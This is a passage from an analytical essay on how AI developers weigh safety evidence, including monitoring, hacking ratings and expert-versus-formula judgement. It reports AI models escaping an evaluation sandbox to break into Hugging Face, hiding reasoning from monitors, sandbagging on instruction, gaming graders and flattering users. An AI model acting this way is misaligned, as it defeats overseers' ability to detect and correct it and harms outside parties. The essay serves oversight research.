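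The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a flaw for the models to find. Real attackers would still face more resistance, because the network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute concluded that the result supported the "Critical" rating for both models. Success on one network does not show that the models can attack many well-protected systems, but the test is a good check on OpenAI's judgement because a different organisation designed it.

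Developers combine evidence about hacking ability differently from evidence about alignment. One working exploit proves that a model can produce it, so a single convincing success can outweigh many failed attempts. With five ordinary, independent tests that each have a 5% false-positive rate, treating any one positive result as decisive would wrongly flag a safe model 23% of the time. Relying on one success is safer for exploits because testers can run them and see whether they work. Evidence that the successes had depended on leaked solutions or planted flaws could have changed the rating, but a few more failures would not have.

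### Better scores and less visible reasoning

The rating did not stop the release, so OpenAI also had to argue that Astra was well behaved and well guarded. The evidence was mixed. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it also had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating there.

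Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or a less effective monitor. Suppose Sol misbehaved seriously 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of those cases. If the monitor flagged Astra 40 times, Astra could have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 80%, or 100 times with the monitor catching 40%.

OpenAI had some reason to prefer the more favourable explanation. Its evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Scores on other alignment evaluations also improved. But OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that evaluation awareness limits what those results show, and Transformer reports that Astra mentioned much more often than Sol that it was being evaluated. If Astra recognises tests and writes down less of its reasoning, that could explain both the better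 scores and the fewer flags.

Measuring the monitor's recall on Astra itself would help settle this. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and uses red teams. Recorded incidents may overstate recall if the models involved wrote down their plans more freely than Astra does. Simulated attacks by Astra are a closer match, and Astra sometimes escaped detection in them.

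The decline in written reasoning weakens several sources of evidence at once. OpenAI's first layer of monitoring uses activations, but the automated investigators behind it rely partly on the reasoning the model writes. When the model writes less, all of those investigators lose evidence, so their agreement that a case is harmless is weaker evidence of safety. Capability tests also become less reliable. When researchers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so undetected, so a low score might mean that the model lacks a capability or that it is hiding one.

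OpenAI's system card for its Astra model reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Transformer reports that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was deeply worried by the trend because monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now". Probes are the obvious candidate to replace it, but their recall on hidden goals was modest in the experiments with planted defects.

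### Metrics that training had shaped

Developers can make a source of evidence unreliable by training the model on it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too flattering. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* traces the flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

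*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The release process had no evaluation for flattery. OpenAI decided that the positive signals outweighed the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

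Counting sources would have led to the same mistake, since there were two good results and one vague complaint. Trial users' approval could not show whether the model was helpful or flattering. If, to use invented figures, 95% of flattering models and 80% of sound ones would do well in such a trial, a good result has a likelihood ratio of 1.19 in favour of flattery. The trial also resembled the training signal, since both measured what users liked, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault in that signal. The testers judged the model by a different standard. OpenAI later committed to blocking releases because of such impressions, even when the metrics look good.

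*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a related accident. While training a model, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that relied on such mentions could have caught at most 88.8% of the shortcuts before the accident and at most 63.6% afterwards. A manager who saw only the 61% drop would have concluded that the training had worked very well, when much of what had changed was how often the model mentioned the shortcuts it took. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

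The discovery depended on having another way to detect shortcuts. Developers therefore need to keep at least one measure out of training, even when it reveals a fault they would like to train out. Anthropic's risk update for Mythos Preview discusses the danger of training against such a measure, which it calls "Goodharting" after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that measures tend to fail once people use them as targets.

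Google's verdict on Gemini 4 Argon drew on tests and training records. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. These findings are compatible, because a model may learn to cheat on its grading without having any tendency to disable its monitors. Sabotage would have been much more serious evidence against the model than the gaming was, but the gaming is a reason to ask whether the model was also trying to score well when it passed the tests.

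### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had turned Artifactory, a server for software packages, into a message board through which they shared information. OpenAI describes several warnings in its technical report:

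| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
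| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Responders found an administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and revoked credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so every warning but the last came in time to prevent the break-in. The alarms worked and people read them, but they failed to connect one alarm to the next. Staff had noticed the message board in late May and again on 27 June, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July were not aware of the board or its significance. They repaired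 the server and restarted the evaluations, and the agents built a new board.

Weighing each signal separately helps explain the advice of 27 June. Agents in a hacking evaluation can be expected to scan networks, so the scan alone was weak evidence that the run had gone out of bounds. Suppose a scan would occur in 80% of out-of-bounds runs and 50% of ordinary ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6. The message board was stronger evidence because no task called for one. If 30% of out-of-bounds runs and 1% of ordinary ones would produce such a board, its likelihood ratio is 30. With a base rate of 2%, the scan alone raises the probability to 3.2%, and the two signals together, if conditionally independent, raise it to 49%.

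Responders may also have thought a serious break-in was too unlikely to justify stopping the run. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Break-ins during testing were evidently more common than anyone outside those companies had known.

Outsiders have examined only part of this history. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for six days on behalf of the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covers 26 June to 13 July, which includes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July but not the sightings in May or the detection on 19 July. OpenAI has admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Fortune,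 2026).

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that one source of evidence was missing, because OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring written reasoning on those evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI tuned a monitor for its review of the incident to the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. If the present system benefited from that work, it would probably do less well on a new kind of failure.

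OpenAI has since adopted an explicit rule for the step that failed. When its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If "conclusively" means 95% sure, they pause whenever the chance of a real violation exceeds 5%. That makes sense if missing a real violation is at least 19 times as bad as pausing needlessly.

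The rule requires people to justify continuing, and it does not rely on anyone remembering earlier warnings. But it would have stopped the run of 27 June only if the monitoring had classed the message board as a likely violation. The responders that day knew what the agents were doing and judged it acceptable, rather than dismissing the alarm as false.

The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, a far larger share than probe-based systems use to screen single exchanges for misuse. OpenAI requires it for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The requirement closes a gap in coverage that combining evidence could not have closed, because a monitor produces no results when it isn't running.

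### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, argues that outsiders should not have to accept anyone's overall judgement of risk, including hers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she thinks it premature to talk of verifying developers' safety claims, because most are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants developers and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, and to publish as much of it as they can.

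Part of her case for publication is that developers learn about one another's methods mainly from public documents, which are rarely detailed enough to copy, because competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information in private. Publication would also involve scientists who stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain less than company staff from rapid progress, and who might therefore weigh speed against safety differently. It would also expose the evaluators to criticism. If an evaluator reports only that a company's practices are adequate, nobody can tell whether the investigation was thorough or lenient.

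The disputes over Mythos Preview and Astra support her argument. Readers who are given only a verdict such as "very low" can agree or disagree, but they cannot tell which step of the developer's reasoning they disagree with. The timing of publication also matters. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, describe a 2025 report that appeared weeks after the model's release and that one governance expert called "meager".

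Developers have reasons to withhold some evidence. A biology red team's best results could help somebody build a weapon, and a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help an attacker, or a model trained on the published text, evade it. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports several new weaknesses in the monitoring that OpenAI had in place by 21 July. Rein and Kaufman gave the company the full 61-page report and published a shorter account.

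Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. Her team described its methods in the Hugging Face investigation but did not publish its prompts or code. The team also stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can use such a statement to judge how much the gaps might matter, but they still have to trust the people who saw the full text.

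The reasons for secrecy apply mostly to the content of tests, and much less to how many people took part in an uplift trial, how often a monitor caught planted misbehaviour, or whether a red team attacked the whole system or one component. A developer could publish most of these details without giving away a recipe or a method of attack, and readers need them to judge how much a clean result shows. The developer might still have to withhold very precise figures about a particular weakness until engineers had fixed it.

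Outside assessors who work inside the company offer a partial alternative. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The agreements include rules for a secure workplace, disputes and delays before publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, and to report to the public as well as the company.

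Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot did not give them the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Wider access would let assessors look for evidence that the company had not thought to show them, such as a message board that one team had noticed and another had not.

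## Whether a formula or a panel of experts should combine the evidence

Bayes' rule, Dempster's rule and the weighted sums are formulas, but AI developers reach most of their verdicts through discussion and written argument. Psychologists have compared judgement with formulas since 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book on the subject. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes two ways of combining the same data about a person, such as test results, life history and interviewers' ratings. In the clinical method, people think the data over and sometimes discuss them at a case conference. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction, and anyone who applies it gets the same result.

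### Formulas against clinicians

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared formulas with clinicians' judgement in predicting human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Clinicians did relatively badly when they had interviews, perhaps because a vivid conversation outweighed duller but more reliable facts. A striking red-team transcript could affect a release committee in the same way.

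A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas a clinician may weigh them differently from one day to the next. The formula's designers can also choose its weights based on what happened to earlier patients or students, which works well when the outcome is common and recorded.

The weights don't have to be very good. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, presented evidence that even formulas with equal weights beat clinical intuition at predicting one number, such as a student's average grade, from others. Some arithmetic helps to explain this. If two uncorrelated predictors on the same scale deserve weights a and b, the correlation between the equally weighted total and the best possible total is

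(a + b) / √(2(a² + b²))

If one predictor deserves twice the weight of the other, the correlation is 0.95. Even at three times the weight, it is 0.89.

Equal weights worked less well in the running example, where counting alarms gave the weak anomaly alarm the same weight as the much stronger probe alarm.

Misuse detection meets the conditions under which formulas did well. Developers can label thousands of harmful requests, and a reviewer can soon find out whether an alarm was right. A verdict on a whole model doesn't meet those conditions. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have about ten bad outcomes for every factor in a formula. A formula that combines four sources would therefore need 40 confirmed unsafe models, and if 2% of models were unsafe, a developer would have to assess about 2,000 to find them.

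Rare and severe outcomes are hard to predict even with many more cases. In *Meta-analysis of longitudinal cohort studies of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients*, Large and colleagues found that the odds of suicide were 4.84 times as high among patients classed as high-risk as among the others, and that this classification had not improved over time. Suppose that 1% of patients die by suicide and that doctors class a quarter of all patients as high-risk. At that odds ratio, about 2.4% of the high-risk group would die by suicide, and about 39% of the deaths would occur in the other group.

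Experts need feedback too, so the lack of it is not a reason to prefer a panel. If a committee has never seen a confirmed failure, its intuitions are untested. People can, however, notice a fact that the formula doesn't include, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents built.

### Scores for safety arguments

Engineers in industries such as oil, rail and defence often justify a system with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed techniques for calculating how much confidence such an argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities), six used Dempster-Shafer theory or its close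 relatives, and one used a weighted average.

Most of the inventors had supported their technique with an example that gave a sensible-looking answer. Graydon and Holloway altered these examples, reusing the inventors' weights where they could, and got implausible results from nine of the twelve techniques. They had no suitable example for the other three.

One of the Dempster-Shafer techniques divides each piece of evidence into support for a claim, support against it, and uncertainty. In the counterexample, a system has 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, a mathematical proof supports the claim that engineers have eliminated the hazard (0.8 for, 0.1 against, 0.1 uncertain). For the last one, a fault analysis (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and test results (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) combine by Dempster's rule:

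(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.815

The technique then averages the hazards, which gives the whole system a score of

(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose that someone entered the wrong premises into the proof for hazard 20. The proof is worthless, so its support drops from 0.8 to 0.05, but the average barely moves:

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

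The inventors judge an argument by whether its support is well above its uncertainty, which is 0.096 here. The system therefore passes with no good evidence about one of its hazards. If the engineers had listed the first 19 hazards as one, the formula would give 0.555 for the same system and evidence.

The averaging causes this problem, not Dempster's rule. In another version, operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the limit allows, and applying the rule reduces its support from 0.815 to 0.326, as it should. The averaging then hides the drop, and the system scores 0.777. An AI developer that averaged its results over 21 kinds of harm could hide a failed biology test in the same way.

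Another technique scores a list of hazards partly on whether someone independent checked it and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway point out that two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence could earn top marks, because records of incompetence also count as information on competence.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that nobody should calculate a score until the argument has passed a logical check. In their method, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first look for reasons to doubt each claim, and a worthless proof would stop the process before any averaging. This answers the counterexample only if the reviewers notice that the proof is worthless. If they don't, they will give it a high score that no formula can correct.

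Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk figures that were too low, while engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's seals. When an AI developer calls a risk "very low", readers can likewise understand the phrase in different ways.

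One of their formulas is useful even to people who distrust the rest:

overall risk = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here P is the confidence that the safety argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct, and R₂ is the risk if it is worthless. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in an argument that the risk is 0.1%, and the risk would be 10% if the argument were worthless. The overall risk is then about 0.6%, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

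### How favourable evidence can lower confidence

Bayes' rule can produce surprising results even when people apply it correctly. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled the confidence that a computer system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, based on a long run of tests and a proof that the software matches its specification. The tests are only as good as the procedure for deciding whether each output was right, and the proof is only as good as the specification.

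In one version of the model, confidence starts at 80.0%. A successful proof alone raises it to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is 96.7%, so adding the proof to the tests makes the remaining doubt almost 90 times as large.

The reason is that software can pass a check because the specification is wrong. In the model, all software passes against a wrong specification, but hardly any passes against a correct one, because hardly any is perfect. A pass therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to almost 4%. People who got the specification wrong have probably misjudged the test outputs too, so the clean tests become much weaker evidence.

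An AI developer could run into the same effect if its definition of harm has a gap. In an invented example of 10,000 assessments, the definition has a gap in 1% of them, and every model in those assessments passes every check based on it. In the other 99%, all safe models and 1% of unsafe ones pass the ordinary tests, while only 5% of safe models and no unsafe ones pass a much stricter audit.

| | All models | Pass the tests | Pass the audit | Pass both |
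|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound definition, safe model | 7,920 | 7,920 | 396 | 396 |
| Sound definition, unsafe model | 1,980 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Definition with a gap, safe model | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Definition with a gap, unsafe model | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Share of models that are safe** | **79.7%** | **99.1%** | **89.9%** | **89.9%** |

Passing either check alone raises the probability that a model is safe. But if a model has already passed the tests, also passing the audit lowers that probability from 99.1% to 89.9%, because the probability of a gap in the definition rises from about 1% to 20%. This effect depends on the audit being so strict that a pass is suspicious. If 90% of safe models passed the audit, passing both checks would raise the probability to 99.3%.

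Littlewood and Wright questioned whether real experts would hold beliefs like those in their example. With less extreme figures, they found that each line of evidence alone left a doubt of 12%, and the two together left 4.5%. If the two lines were independent, the doubt would have fallen further, to 1.4%. A second line of evidence can therefore help a good deal, but a perfect score on a very hard evaluation is still a reason to check the grading.

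### Estimates of confidence and risk for AI

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied an earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case which argues that an AI model cannot give attackers meaningful help with hacking. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993 to the power of 7 is about 0.95). They doubted that anyone could be that confident in claims about the future, but thought that trying to estimate the numbers could improve the argument.

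Barrett and colleagues proposed using a panel of language models instead of human experts to make the estimates. This makes the process easy to repeat, but the models may share many of their errors with one another, as the studies of AI judges found.

The 99.3% partly reflects the rules used to combine the components. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed those rules, no longer recommend them for general use. Both rules lower confidence as the argument gets longer, largely regardless of how its parts are related. Some claims are steps in a chain of reasoning, but others are separate reasons to believe the same thing, and those should raise confidence.

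Other researchers estimate the harm itself. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyber-attack. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage, and linked these figures to AI models' scores on two hacking benchmarks. They combined the estimates using a Bayesian network. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected harm.

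Nine security experts made estimates for one of the scenarios, discussed their differences and then estimated again. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. They also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the experts disagreed most about the most capable AI systems. Language models used in place of the experts gave similar probabilities but often lower quantities, and their estimates were less uncertain.

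Errors in the four factors also multiply. If each factor could be between half and twice its estimate, and the errors are independent, the corresponding range for the product is a quarter to four times its estimate. If all the errors are in the same direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 16. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that experts can find out where they disagree.

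*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports an earlier exercise in which eleven of the twenty invited experts estimated how much AI would improve a cybercrime group's chance of successfully developing and using malware. They put the uplift at 5% to 10% for the models of the time, which included OpenAI's o1. AI models have since become much better at hacking, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. Estimates like these can go out of date before anyone has collected the outcomes needed to check them.

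### Triggers, overrides and separate verdicts

Developers can also combine fixed rules with judgement. Many already use capability thresholds, which are preset triggers. Murray and colleagues object that such a trigger does not measure risk, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It also treats each capability separately, although several together may be more dangerous. But because people agree on a trigger before they know the result, an unwelcome result is harder to explain away.

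If one source is enough to flag a model as unsafe, adding sources produces more false alarms. Suppose four independent sources each have a false-positive rate of 5%. The chance that at least one flags a safe model is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. With ten sources, it is 40%. To keep the total at 5% with four sources, each would need a rate of about 1.3%, and the stricter thresholds would miss more unsafe models. The total is lower when the sources' false alarms tend to coincide, but such sources also add less information.

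The sources in the running example have false-positive rates of 5% to 20%, so the problem is worse:

| Rule for escalating | Unsafe models escalated | Safe models escalated | Cost per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four sources | 97% | 45.3% | 451 |
| Probe or evaluation | 88% | 14.5% | 171 |
| Probe alone | 80% | 10.0% | 146 |
| Weighted sum | 70% | 4.1% | 112 |

Never escalating gives a loss of 240, and letting any single source trigger escalation gives almost twice that. Letting only the two strongest sources trigger it still gives a higher loss than using the probe alone, because a failed evaluation leads to escalation even when the other three results are reassuring.

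An "any source" rule makes more sense when the next step takes little effort. If that step were only a closer reading of the evidence, with a tenth of the effort of a full escalation, the false alarms would take 44 units of effort instead of 444. The rule also suits findings that people can check quickly and conclusively, such as a working exploit.

Another option is to follow a formula but let reviewers override it if they record why. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. The danger is that reviewers start to treat too many cases as exceptions of this kind.

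Bayes' rule gives a way to test an override. In the running example, a reviewer who wants to bring the probability down from 13.9% to below the 7.7% threshold needs a new fact with a likelihood ratio below 0.52, meaning one at least about twice as likely to turn up with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Discovering that the anomaly alarm came from another model's log would also be enough, because removing the alarm lowers the probability to 6.1%. An impression that the model is well behaved would not be enough if it came from the clean evaluation, which the formula has already counted.

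If reviewers record the formula's figure, their own decision and the reason for it, the developer can later compare their decisions with the formula's results. Release decisions alone are too few for a useful comparison, so the developer could also test the formula and the reviewers on a mixture of sound models and models with planted defects. Overrides that permit a release deserve more scrutiny than overrides that delay one, because the running example treats a miss as 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

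A panel can also supply the numbers for a formula to combine. For example, experts could estimate how often a particular red team would miss an unsafe model, and Bayes' rule could combine their estimate with the other evidence. The psychologists' results concern how people combine facts, and do not show that a formula can replace people in gathering the facts.

Panel members should write down their estimates before they talk, so that they don't sway one another. By Kish's formula, five reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, but to only 1.2 if the first speaker's influence raises the correlation to 0.8. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the method behind the cyber-attack models, uses a four-step procedure designed to reduce overconfidence, in which each expert gives a best guess and a range.

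The reviewers still need to talk, because one of them may know something that the others don't, as with the message board at OpenAI. After exchanging such facts, each reviewer can make a second estimate in private. The developer should keep both sets of estimates. If the first ranged from 1% to 40% and the second were all near 8%, a later reader will want to know whether the reviewers had learned a new fact or had followed the most senior person, who spoke first.
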